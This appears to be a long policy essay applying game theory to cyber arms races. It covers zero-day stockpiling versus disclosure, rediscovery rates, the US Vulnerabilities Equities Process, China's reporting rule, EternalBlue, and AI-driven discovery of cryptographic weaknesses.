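The submarine example works because a missile submarine is poor at attacking other submarines. Buchanan, in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, argues that states cannot separate defence from attack in this way when they break into each other's networks. A state that wants even the option of a serious attack must get inside the target's network in advance to learn how it works and fit its code to that system, though it may never intend to use the option.

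States also break into computers to defend themselves. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the NSA got into computers that Chinese hackers were using to launch operations. It found data on past victims and future targets, and details of the hackers and their tools. A defender who knows an attack is coming can often block it easily, so intrusions like this are among the most useful defences a government has.

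The victim therefore has to judge whether an intruder is looking for warning of an attack or preparing one. Buchanan expects that judgment to depend largely on how much the victim already trusts the other state and how important the network is. It is hard to rule out an attack, because an intruder who came for information can later decide to do damage. Wiping the disks of an ordinary company network, as Iran did to Saudi Aramco, takes no more access than a defensive intrusion. Such an attack does less damage than one built for a particular target, but it can still be serious.

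The security dilemma requires only that a victim build up its own forces in response to an attack, as South Korea did. It can therefore arise even though, as Beckerman points out, cyberattacks rarely escalate.

In Jervis's table, intrusions belong in the top row, where offence and defence look alike. Other parts of cyber security, such as patches and backups, belong in the bottom row, where the two can be told apart. They are like Jervis's example of bars on windows, which alarm only burglars. A state that wanted to stop arming on its own could give up its intrusions and keep these defences without alarming its rivals. But it would lose the warning that its intrusions had provided, and it would have no simple way to prove to a rival that they had ended.

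### Four games that produce the same race

In 1903 a British general wrote a memorandum on whether Britain should build a railway towards Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. He reasoned that Britain would gain a defensive advantage if only it built, and would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, the railways would cancel out and Britain would have wasted a good deal of money. He therefore recommended building. Jervis found the memorandum useful because its author ranked the outcomes as a game theorist would, but noticed that the general never considered the possibility that neither side would build.

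How Britain and Russia ranked that missing outcome matters because several different rankings lead both sides to arm. *Arms Races and Cooperation* examines such rankings one state at a time, since two rivals may rank the outcomes differently. The table below gives four common rankings, each named after the game in which both players hold it.

| Game | Outcomes from best to worst | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival arms |
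|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Arm alone; neither arms; both arm; hold back alone | Arm | Arm |
| Stag hunt | Neither arms; arm alone; both arm; hold back alone | Hold back | Arm |
| Chicken | Arm alone; neither arms; hold back alone; both arm | Arm | Hold back |
| Deadlock | Arm alone; both arm; neither arms; hold back alone | Arm | Arm |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by arming whatever its rival does, so it would arm even if it fully trusted the rival not to. Both will hold back only if something changes the payoffs, or if they expect to deal with each other often enough that arming now would lose them more in later cooperation than it gains.

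The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if every one of them stays in place, and any of them may leave to chase a rabbit. Each prefers the stag, so nobody has a reason to leave except the fear that someone else will. In an arms race like this, if one state stops and its rival can see that it has, the race may end, because the rival then does best by stopping too. As Plous described them, the superpowers of the late Cold War were in a stag hunt, and each was wrong about what the other wanted. Even a government that is content today can't bind its successors, so its rival may still arm against a future leader.

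In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the worst outcome is a collision. A state that is sure its rival will go on arming therefore does better to back down, but each side hopes the other will do so first. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, pointed out that repetition can make this worse, because a driver who refuses to swerve today gains a reputation that may frighten the other driver tomorrow. Downs and colleagues left chicken out of their analysis as "highly unstable" and unrealistic for a race in which both sides keep arming. That seems right for the slow accumulation of exploits and access, but chicken better describes a crisis in which both sides threaten to use them.

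In deadlock, at least one state would rather have the race than a mutual halt, so no bargain to stop is possible. Such a state behaves just as it would in a prisoner's dilemma, and an observer could tell the difference only from its opinion of a treaty. Oye advised scholars who see conflict to suspect deadlock before looking for subtle reasons why two states failed to achieve a common interest. If Rovner is right that cyber competition is mostly spying, much of it may be deadlock, because governments that like reading each other's secrets would not welcome an agreement to stop.

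In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, the only formal requirement for an arms race is that each side prefers mutual arming to cutting back alone. The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and deadlock all meet it, and the two rivals need not be playing the same one. If A has stag hunt preferences and B has deadlock preferences, B arms whatever A does, and A arms in reply. If A then stops to show good faith, it gets its worst outcome and B gets its best.

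A state can sometimes change the incentives by acting alone. Oye's example is a superpower that buys defensive weapons instead of offensive ones, which reduces what it could gain from a surprise attack and gives its rival less to fear. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts went further and argued that the United States would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because a less vulnerable rival would be less nervous. But these steps often have a drawback, because an action that limits what a state can gain from cheating its rival may also make it easier for the rival to cheat that state.

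### A rival that might want superiority

Some states want more than safety. In 1935 Britain and Germany agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one, but Hitler had no intention of keeping to the treaty and used the time to arm. Jervis thought the British made this mistake partly because they believed that mutual fear had caused the First World War, and so treated an aggressor as if it were merely insecure. Critics of restraint in cyberspace could argue that China or Russia also wants more than safety. If a rival does want superiority, a state that stops arming alone only helps it.

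Acting on this is difficult because a government does not know which kind of rival it has, and a small doubt may be enough to start a race that neither side wants. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) proved this in *Arms Races and Negotiations* with a model in which only the government itself knows its cost of arming. Here is a version with simple numbers. A government caught unarmed by an armed rival loses 100. One that arms alone gains 1, less its cost of arming. That cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50 and can include political or moral costs that outsiders cannot observe.

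Only 2 per cent of governments have a cost of arming below 1, and they arm whatever their rival does. The other 98 per cent would most like neither side to arm, but each faces a 2 per cent chance of meeting a rival that always arms. Arming spares it that 2 per cent chance of losing 100, which is worth 2, and gives it a 98 per cent chance of gaining 1 by arming alone. Arming is therefore worth almost 3, so governments with costs below about 3 also arm, which brings the share to 6 per cent. The greater risk of meeting an armed rival leads more governments to arm, and the share rises to 14 per cent, then 29, 60 and finally 100. In the only equilibrium, both sides arm for certain. The chain can stop early if governments with low costs are rare enough, but it doesn't when costs are spread evenly.

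Baliga and Sjöström also found that talking can break the chain, even though nothing holds a government to its word and every government has a reason to sound peaceful, since it wants its rival to stay unarmed. In the example, governments with costs above about 13, roughly three-quarters of them, call themselves doves and mean it. Those with costs below about 4 also call themselves doves, and then arm. Those in between call themselves hawks. Two hawks can trust each other not to arm, because the governments that always arm call themselves doves. A hawk and a dove both arm. Two doves hold back unless one of them is lying, and with the middle group calling itself hawks, liars are few enough for an honest dove to take the chance. Neither side arms in 58 per cent of cases, compared with none when governments don't talk. As the gain from arming alone shrinks towards zero, that figure approaches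 100 per cent.

Talk of this kind helps only if the underlying game is probably a stag hunt. It is useless in a prisoner's dilemma, where each government already knows that the other will arm. It also doesn't resolve every source of doubt. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) distinguish between uncertainty about a rival's aims or strength, poor observation of its actions, and confusion about its beliefs. In cyberspace a government may face all three at once. It could come to trust the other side's leaders and still find an intruder in its power grid, with no way of knowing whether they sent it.

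Actions can reassure a rival better than words if a hostile state would not take them. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that this works only if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation, so that taking the risk reveals which kind a state is. A public promise never to attack power grids does not meet this condition, because a state planning such an attack could make the same promise without giving anything up. Telling a rival where one has hidden access in its grid would come much closer, because a state that meant to use the access would lose it by revealing it. The rival would still wonder how much more access the state had.

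## Why would a state keep a software flaw secret instead of having it fixed?

Moore and colleagues used a game to model whether two rival states would both report zero-days to the product's maker. They found that at least one state would always have a reason not to, even though reporting protects both states and so looks like one of the easiest ways to show restraint.

### One flaw and two states

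The game concerns a single flaw in a program that both states use. State A finds it first with probability p and state B with probability 1 − p, so p measures A's skill compared with B's and is 0.5 when the two are evenly matched. The finder can defend by reporting the flaw to the maker, who fixes it at once for everybody, or stockpile the flaw by keeping it secret for later use.

If the first finder stockpiles, the other state still has a chance r, the rediscovery rate, of finding the same flaw. If it does, it faces the same choice, so the game can end in four ways.

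| What happens | First finder gets | Other state gets |
|---|---|---|
| First finder reports the flaw | 0 | 0 |
| First finder keeps it; the other finds it and reports it | 0 | 0 |
| First finder keeps it; the other finds it and keeps it too | −δ | −δ |
| First finder keeps it; the other never finds it | 1 − δ | −1 − δ |

The 1 is the value of having a weapon that the rival lacks, and the rival loses the same amount by living under the threat. The social cost, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the harm each country suffers, mostly from crime, while the flaw stays open. If δ is 0.2, the harm to each country is a fifth of the value of being the only one with the weapon.

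A state that finds a flaw can't tell whether it is the first to do so, because a rival that already has it keeps quiet. Each state therefore chooses one policy and applies it whenever it finds the flaw. (At first Moore and colleagues tied the chance of rediscovery to the second state's skill. They later made r a separate number, as here, and the two versions agree when p and r are both 0.5.)

### Why mutual defence breaks down

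Suppose A knows that B reports every flaw it finds. If A does the same, it gets 0. If A stockpiles instead, it gets 1 − δ when it finds a flaw that B never finds, but still gets 0 if B finds the flaw, before or after A does, and has it fixed. Stockpiling is therefore worth p(1 − r)(1 − δ) to A on average, which is more than 0 as long as δ is below 1, A sometimes finds flaws first and B sometimes misses them. The same is true for B, so mutual defence is a Nash equilibrium only if δ = 1, when crime costs as much as the weapon is worth.

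A can safely stockpile flaws because B will deal with any that both states find. A second game in the same paper, in which states attack with their flaws instead of storing them, also has no equilibrium in which both states defend.

The proof assumes that A loses nothing when it keeps a flaw secret and B later has it fixed, although criminals may have used the flaw in the meantime. Suppose this interim harm averages 0.1, δ is 0.4 and the rediscovery rate r is 0.9. When A finds a flaw first and keeps it secret, it has a one in ten chance of remaining the sole holder and gaining 0.6, for an average gain of 0.06. In the other nine cases it suffers the interim harm, for an average loss of 0.09. Both A and B then do better to report flaws, so mutual defence is an equilibrium after all. This requires a very high rediscovery rate, however. If r is 0.5, the average gain from keeping the flaw secret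 is 0.30, and no interim harm smaller than δ can outweigh it.

### Two evenly matched rivals

When p and r are both 0.5, A alone finds the flaw in a quarter of cases, B alone in another quarter, and both in the remaining half. The table gives A's average result for two values of δ.

| A's policy | B's policy | A gets if δ = 0.2 | A gets if δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | Defend | 0.20 | 0.15 |
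| Defend | Defend | 0 | 0 |
| Stockpile | Stockpile | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Defend | Stockpile | −0.30 | −0.35 |

In the column for δ = 0.2, a state that stockpiles alone is the sole holder in a quarter of cases and gains 0.8 each time, an average gain of 0.20 over all cases. Its rival loses 1.2 in the same quarter, an average loss of 0.30. If both stockpile, their advantages cancel out on average, leaving each with 0.20 of harm from crime. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by stockpiling, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both defended.

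When δ rises to 0.4, the last two rows change places. If B stockpiles, A now loses 0.40 by stockpiling too but only 0.35 by defending, so A does better to stop even if B doesn't. If B defends, A still does better to stockpile. The game is now chicken, and in each of its two equilibria one state defends while the other stockpiles.

Stopping alone then improves A's result by 0.05, but it improves B's by 0.55, from −0.40 to 0.15. As in the contest model, a government that compares itself with its rival might keep stockpiling even though stopping would improve its own result.

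### How much harm it takes

To find the point at which defending alone starts to pay, suppose that B stockpiles. A's choice then matters only when A finds the flaw. If B has not found it, stockpiling gives A 1 − δ instead of 0, and for even rivals this happens with probability ½(1 − r). If B has found it too, stockpiling costs A δ, and this happens with probability r. A should therefore stockpile as long as

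½(1 − r)(1 − δ) ≥ rδ

which simplifies to

δ ≤ (1 − r)/(1 + r).

The more often rivals find the same flaws (a higher r), the less a secret flaw is worth, and the less harm from crime (δ) states will tolerate to keep one. If r is 0.1, both states stockpile flaws unless δ is above about 0.82. That threshold falls to 0.33 when r is 0.5 and to 0.05 when r is 0.9.

As δ rises, the weaker of two unequal rivals stops stockpiling flaws first. If A finds a flaw first 80 per cent of the time and r is 0.5, A stockpiles up to a δ of 0.44 and B only up to 0.17. Between those values, A stockpiles flaws and B reports them to be fixed. Moore and colleagues admit that B's restraint makes little practical difference, because a state with few skilled researchers has few flaws to report.

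In *Cyber-sword v. cyber-shield*, a version of their paper for policymakers, Friedman, Moore and Procaccia modelled two policies that the United States could adopt alone. One is a national system for detecting intrusions, which might catch a rival testing its exploits. When they doubled the American chance of rediscovering a rival's flaw, the rival became more willing to defend. The other is to make American organisations disclose their losses from break-ins, so that officials take the harm more seriously. When they doubled the harm to the United States of being at a disadvantage, the United States became less likely to stockpile. The original paper also notes that, perversely, if Russia tolerated cybercriminals, δ would rise and governments might patch more.

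### How often two people find the same flaw

Researchers have long disagreed about how likely it is that someone else will find the same flaw. Eric Rescorla, a computer security specialist, argued that rediscovery must be very rare because software contains so many flaws. Andy Ozment studied flaws in Microsoft products from 2002 to 2004 and found that a second person reported about 8 per cent of them before they became public. Moore and colleagues used this work to suggest that the chance of rediscovery was about 0.1 for Windows, where they expected aggressive stockpiling of flaws.

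Two larger studies appeared in 2017. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined more than 200 exploits from a private group that had kept many of them secret for years, and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in such a collection within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris looked for duplicates among more than 4,300 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and the encryption software OpenSSL, and put the rate of rediscovery at 15 to 20 per cent a year.

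| Study | Share found again | Highest δ at which even rivals both stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | About 8% before publication | 0.85 |
| Ablon and Bogart | 5.7% within a year | 0.89 |
| Herr, Schneier and Morris | 15–20% within a year | 0.67–0.74 |

Even at the top of this range, two evenly matched rivals both stockpile flaws unless the harm each suffers from an unpatched flaw is at least two-thirds of the weapon's value.

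But r depends on how long a state means to keep a flaw. Ablon and Bogart found that exploits and the flaws behind them survived for 6.9 years on average. If outsiders kept finding 5.7 per cent of them a year, r over that period would be about a third, and the threshold would fall to 0.5. At 15 to 20 per cent a year, r would be 0.67 to 0.79, and the threshold 0.20 to 0.12. A state that plans to use a flaw within months therefore has much more reason to keep it than a state stockpiling flaws for a possible war.

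These studies also measured something different from the r in the game. They could count a rediscovery only if someone reported or published the flaw, so they would miss two intelligence services secretly holding the same one, and in that respect the figures are too low. But most of the people they counted were researchers who wanted the flaw fixed, and the chance that one particular rival finds it must be lower than the chance that anybody does.

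When an outsider finds a flaw and has it fixed, both states get 0, whatever they had planned. If this happens to half of all flaws, every payoff halves, but the ranking of the outcomes and the threshold stay the same. Outside researchers therefore lower the stakes without giving either state a new reason to defend.

### Where the game is too simple

As evidence that countries share software, Friedman and colleagues pointed out that around 2010 about 90 per cent of internet users had Windows and two server programs ran over 75 per cent of websites. China has since been moving government offices and state-owned companies to Chinese software. When the United States finds a flaw in a program that only China uses, its own δ is zero, and it has no selfish reason to report the flaw. Each country will find more flaws of this kind as their software diverges.

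The assumption that makers fix flaws at once is a bigger problem for the model, because owners are slow to install fixes and even a well-known flaw stays useful to attackers. Moore and colleagues noted that everyone knew the control systems in power stations and refineries were insecure, so rivals would probably find the same weaknesses and r would be close to 1. The model therefore predicted little stockpiling there, which they thought matched the few attacks reported by 2010. Since then, a Russian-backed group has used a known flaw when it cut power in Ukraine, and Volt Typhoon has hidden inside American infrastructure.

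In reality there are also more than two rivals. If five states each have a 10 per cent chance of finding a flaw, the chance that none of them finds it is only 59 per cent. Moore and colleagues warned that even a third player might distort their results.

The model also assumes that two stockpiles of the same flaw cancel out. This fits weapons better than spying, because two intelligence services that hold the same flaw in an email program can both use it. The game between them may therefore be closer to deadlock, with higher values of r doing less to discourage stockpiling.

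Finally, the model treats each flaw as a separate game, so neither state can punish the other in a later one. Rivals who find thousands of flaws over many years might each hold back for fear of what the other would do next.

### What AI does to rediscovery

The three rediscovery studies all predate AI systems that can search for flaws on their own. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* notes that one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself across a very wide range of software.

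AI can spoil a stockpile of secret flaws by helping defenders find them. In an early case, Google announced in July 2025 that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a serious flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about. Whoever held the flaw lost it, though the rediscovery was not fully independent, because Google's intelligence analysts had clues that attackers were preparing to use some flaw, and those clues narrowed the search.

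AI could raise or lower r, the chance that B has also found any given flaw in A's stockpile. Suppose current methods can find 1,000 flaws in a program and B has found a random 100 of them, so r is 10 per cent. If AI allows B to find 600 of the 1,000, r rises to 60 per cent and the threshold for even rivals falls from 0.82 to 0.25. But if AI also brings within reach 10,000 flaws that people would never have found, and B finds 600 of the 11,000, r is only about 5 per cent and stockpiling is safer than before.

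Security specialists ask whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Schneier, following the security expert Dan Geer, argued in 2014 that the answer should decide whether a government discloses the flaws it finds. If flaws are sparse, each fix leaves attackers noticeably fewer ways in, but if they are dense, a government gains little safety by disclosing the few it has kept secret.

Two other effects make a high r more likely. Rival states may use similar models, trained on much of the same public code, that tend to search in the same places. AI searches are also easier to repeat, since a rival can run a good model on the same program a thousand times, while a human researcher's hunch may never occur to anyone else.

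Greater supply also lowers the military value of each flaw. A state with fifty ways into Windows gains little from another, but the new flaw may leave its hospitals as exposed as the first did. Since δ measures harm relative to military value, it rises when that value falls. Crime may also be raising δ. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, and that hospitals and water treatment plants were among the likely targets.

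If both r and δ are rising, a state has more reason to report flaws even while its rival keeps them secret. Above the threshold, the model predicts a game of chicken, in which each state would rather the other did the reporting, so it does not predict that both will report.

### How Washington decides

In the United States, a committee decides case by case whether to report each zero-day the government has found or keep it secret. The procedure is called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The committee's members come from about ten departments and agencies, including the NSA, the CIA and the departments of the Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. The White House published the rules in November 2017, and they favour disclosure unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy.

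The committee brings the social cost of leaving a flaw open into the decision. Moore and colleagues suspected that military commanders underestimate this cost, which falls mainly on companies and the public. A treasury official who worries about banks has a reason to speak up for them.

American officials have said that the government reports more than 90 per cent of the flaws it finds. The first public count, for 2023, lists 39 reported zero-days, ten of which had come up for review in earlier years. It omits the number kept, so outsiders cannot check the percentage.

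A high rate of disclosure doesn't necessarily contradict the game, in which a technically strong state has the least reason to report anything. The model gives every flaw the same value, but real flaws vary enormously. An agency can report nine flaws in obscure products and keep one in a system that its rival's army depends on. Flaws that the government obtains under secrecy agreements with sellers or foreign partners can also bypass the normal review. The disclosure rate would be more informative if it covered only the flaws that the agencies wanted to keep.

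AI makes this procedure harder to run because officials cannot debate thousands of flaws one by one. Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, written with Jason Healey, argues that the process must change to handle the many vulnerabilities AI will discover. The article notes that some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to report them. A default rule might cope better with the volume. For example, the government could report everything it finds with AI unless an agency asks to keep a particular flaw and explains why rivals are unlikely to find it.

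### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report a flaw to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about it. The rules also restrict researchers from publishing flaws before a fix exists and from giving the details to foreign organisations other than the maker. *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), published by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traces how these reports reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

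China's reporting rule undermines one of the game's main assumptions, that a state must choose between using a flaw and fixing it. China's agencies can learn of a flaw two days after the software's maker does and use it until the maker issues a fix and customers install it. For industrial control systems that usually takes months, long enough for an intelligence service with an exploit ready. Because China also gets the fix, its own society suffers less harm than that of a state that stockpiles flaws.

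If the NSA reports a flaw to a company that must also report it in China, Chinese agencies may receive it before American customers have a fix. Defending alone is then worse for the United States than it is in the game, and the harm grows the longer the maker takes to fix the flaw. The NSA can reduce this harm by sending a proposed fix with its report.

A government could get the benefits of such a rule without stockpiling flaws by requiring the ministry to use the reports only for defence. But rivals could not check that the ministry complied, and they cannot check the American committee either.

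### When a stockpile leaks

In practice a rival can steal a flaw as well as find one, a possibility the game leaves out. The NSA held an exploit called EternalBlue, which used a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. Nakashima and Timberg (2017) reported in the Washington Post article *NSA officials worried about the day its potent hacking tool would get loose* that the agency had used it for more than five years and that some officials had discussed whether it was too dangerous to keep.

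Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, apparently after the NSA warned it that the exploit had been stolen. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it. On 12 May a program called WannaCry used the exploit to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, scrambling their files and demanding payment. It disrupted around a third of the hospital trusts in England. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, which was aimed at Ukraine but spread through multinational companies. A White House estimate put the damage at more than $10 billion.

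Stockpiling was only partly to blame for this. A fix had been available for two months before WannaCry and for three before NotPetya. NotPetya also stole passwords to move between computers, so it could infect machines whose owners had installed the fix. But if the NSA had reported the flaw years earlier, many more computers would have had the fix by 2017, and the exploit the thieves published would have been less useful.

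The risk of theft raises δ, the expected harm to society from leaving a flaw open. Suppose the ordinary harm from an open flaw is 0.1, the chance of losing it to thieves is 10 per cent, and a theft would do harm worth 3, three times the value of the weapon. Then δ is 0.1 + (0.1 × 3) = 0.4. For evenly matched rivals, this makes defending alone worthwhile if r is 0.5, where the threshold is 0.33, but not if r is 0.1, where it is 0.82.

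Much of the harm from EternalBlue also fell outside the United States, including on British patients and a Danish shipping company. Neither was represented on the committee in Washington that decides whether to report flaws. A state that counts only its own losses will keep some flaws secret that it would report if it also counted losses in other countries.

### A flaw that no company can patch

A case in December 2026 fit neither of the game's choices. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet". Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them. The companies had already told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the names of the affected algorithms.

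According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the companies and the government had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged operators of the most sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies said these methods rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

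These weaknesses are in the mathematics rather than in one company's code, so the only fix is to replace the affected methods wherever people use them, from web browsers to banks. Anthropic and OpenAI expected to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. Publishing the details at once would have helped attackers throughout the changeover, but keeping quiet would have left everyone else with no reason to hurry. The NSA's notice, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), added that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, and replacing the cryptography cannot protect messages they have already copied.

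So the government and the companies announced that weaknesses existed but not what they were. This secrecy caused problems too. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how security specialists tried to work out the secret from scraps of information. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that the two main families of current public encryption were affected, while Schneier passed on a report that cryptographers had "broken", in their technical sense of the word, one widely used method. Officials confirmed neither. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that one US official felt the need to say that "Bank accounts are not being drained".

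The case offers tentative evidence about r. Two companies separately found weaknesses within what they called "recent months", but they did not say in their statement that they had found the same one, and they have withheld the exact timing. If it was the same weakness, a secret of this kind may last months, whereas the exploits in Ablon and Bogart's collection lasted years. A Reuters report carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) mentions estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. That gap is a rough guide to how long an American company could expect to have a discovery to itself if the discovery depends mainly on the strength of its model.

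Soghoian raised the possibility that the NSA had found the weaknesses before the AI companies did, since the weaknesses had always existed and the agency employs many mathematicians. If so, the NSA was stockpiling them, and the companies were the second finder in the game, the one that reports the flaw. Only people with access to classified records can know whether this happened.

Geo News reports that the NSA is considering rules that would give it a first look at significant code-breaking results and require security clearances for sensitive work. A first look resembles China's 48-hour rule in one important respect, because an agency that both breaks and protects codes would learn of a flaw before the public did. Soghoian objects that outsiders never know whether it is "the sword or the shield calling the shots" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption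 research*).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused their AI research on cryptography at the agency's request, according to Reuters' sources, although VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied. Anthropic and OpenAI argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The game supports this argument. If δ is 0.2 and r is 0.5, a state that searches for flaws and reports them all loses 0.30 on average against an evenly matched rival that stockpiles. If the state stops searching, it has no flaws to report and loses 1.2 on every flaw that its rival finds and keeps secret.

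## Does the side that moves first gain?

A state can be the first to find a flaw, the first to attack in a crisis, or the first to master a new technology, such as AI that searches for flaws. Each takes different preparations, though officials often speak of them as one advantage. To find flaws first, a state hires researchers. To strike first, it needs hidden access to its rival's networks and leaders who will use it quickly. To reach a technology first, it pays for laboratories and may neglect safety. A government could drop out of one of these contests and stay in the others.

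### Finding a flaw first

Moore and colleagues also designed a game called "cyber-hawk", in which a state that keeps a flaw secret uses it to attack, unlike in the stockpiling game. The first state to attack gains 1 and its victim loses 1. If either state reports the flaw before an attack, the maker fixes it and both get 0.

As before, p is the chance that A finds the flaw first, and so measures A's skill. Similarly, q measures A's readiness to attack. If both states hold the same flaw, A uses it first with probability q and B with probability 1 − q. The table gives A's average result when p, q and the rediscovery rate r are all 0.5. B's result is always the negative of A's.

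| | B attacks | B defends |
|---|---|---|
| **A attacks** | 0 | +0.25 |
| **A defends** | −0.25 | 0 |

Attacking is better for A whatever B does. A alone finds the flaw in a quarter of cases, so it gains 0.25 if it attacks while B defends by reporting everything. B alone finds the flaw in another quarter, so A loses 0.25 if it defends while B attacks.

This game leaves out any harm that both sides suffer, so one side's loss is always the other's gain. Mutual attack is then no worse than mutual defence, and the two states have no reason to sign a treaty. Suppose instead that each attack also reduces both states' payoffs by 0.1, through lost trade or the risk of a wider war. Both then get −0.1 if both attack and 0 if both defend, yet each still does better to attack, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If the shared harm is more than a third of what an attack is worth, a state does better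 to defend even against a rival that attacks.

A state with a q above 0.5 always attacks, however skilled its rival, because it wins if it alone has the flaw and will probably strike first if both have it. If the two states are equally skilled and r is 0.5, a slower state should report its flaws when its q is below 0.25. At a q of 0.1, it loses 0.40 on average by trying to attack and 0.25 by defending.

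Moore and colleagues used this result to suggest why Russia had pushed for a treaty banning offensive cyber operations and the United States had resisted it. If the United States kept the treaty and Russia secretly broke it, the American q would fall, and the United States would defend while Russia attacked. By the same reasoning, a state that gives up striking first without a treaty also loses, but once it has decided to do so, secret flaws are worth much less to it and it may as well have them fixed.

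Whether a state gains more from skill or speed depends on r. If the two states start out even and r is 0.1, A gains 0.18 by raising p from 0.5 to 0.6, but only 0.02 by raising q by the same amount. If r is 0.9, A gains 0.02 from the change in p and 0.18 from the change in q. Each state therefore has more reason to hire better researchers when rivals seldom find the same flaws, and more reason to attack sooner when they usually do.

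The game leaves out retaliation, and every attack in it succeeds. Both omissions make attacking look better than it is.

### Striking first out of fear

A state may also attack because it expects to be attacked. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) compared this to a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar on the stairs. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

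Schelling gave peace a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and simultaneous attacks 0. The first-strike advantage, which is the difference between attacking first and being attacked first, is 1. Peace is the best outcome for both, so neither would attack if each were sure the other wouldn't. But the rival might attack anyway, by accident or because it secretly prefers war. If the chance of that is 0.2, holding back is worth 0.7 on average and attacking 0.4. The two options are worth the same when the chance is 0.5. In general, if a successful surprise is worth h and being surprised −h, a state should hold back while the chance is below 1 − h.

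Schelling found that between two calculating players who know these numbers, fear does not build up as each worries about the other's worry. If the risk is below the threshold on both sides, each can see that the other has no reason to attack out of fear. If it is above the threshold on even one side, both attack.

Fear grows step by step if leaders respond to it by becoming more alert. A warning system can mistake a seagull for a bomber or miss a real bomber, and making one error rarer makes the other more common. A frightened government sets its system to react to less evidence, which raises the chance that it will attack by mistake. Its rival is now in more danger and does the same. An intruder in a missile-warning network is a similarly ambiguous signal.

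Suppose a state's rival has a 0.6 chance of attacking irrationally. Holding back is then worth 0.1 to the state and attacking is worth 0.2, so the state attacks. The rival foresees this and attacks too, and both get 0. If the state were incapable of surprise, attacking would be worth nothing to it, so it would hold back, and the rival would no longer have to fear a pre-emptive attack. Schelling concluded that a state in this position should visibly weaken its own capacity for surprise, or even pay to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared such a state to a business partner who buys the other partner a padlock for their shared vault.

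Hidden access to a rival's command network has the opposite effect, because it makes a surprise attack more likely to succeed. If each side's surprise attack succeeds with probability Q, the threshold, the highest risk the two sides can tolerate, becomes 1 − Qh. With h at 0.8, raising Q from 0.5 to 1 lowers the threshold from 0.6 to 0.2.

### Striking first to exploit a lead

In Schelling's model, the two sides know each other's capabilities. Kanniainen added secret cyber programmes, which may fail, to the contest over a prize. Each state knows whether its own programme has worked but not whether its rival's has. A state whose programme has worked can destroy part of the enemy's conventional forces just before a war.

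Suppose the prize is worth 100, each side has 25 units of conventional arms, and fighting costs each side 55. Without cyberweapons neither side fights, because an even chance of winning 100 is worth only 50. Now suppose A has a working cyberweapon that can destroy 40 per cent of B's forces. A's chance of winning rises to 62.5 per cent if B's programme has failed, but stays at 50 per cent if B can strike back in the same way.

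If A thinks B's programme has a 20 per cent chance of having worked, A's chance of winning is 60 per cent and it gains 5 on average by attacking. If A puts B's chance of success at 80 per cent, it expects to lose 2.5 and holds back. A state whose programme has worked is thus most tempted to attack when cyber programmes usually fail, because its rival's has probably failed. The temptation is stronger in Kanniainen's full model, where war also costs less when fewer enemy forces survive.

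In the model, the leading state has a reason to keep building. Conventional arms bring diminishing returns, but cyberweapons bring increasing ones. Between equal armies, an attack that destroys 20 per cent of the enemy's forces adds about 6 percentage points to the chance of winning, while going from 80 to 100 per cent adds 17. Investment stops only when a further improvement would cost more than it is worth. If only one side has a cyberweapon, both spend slightly less on conventional arms (23.4 each instead of 25 when the weapon can destroy 40 per cent of the enemy's forces), but war becomes more likely.

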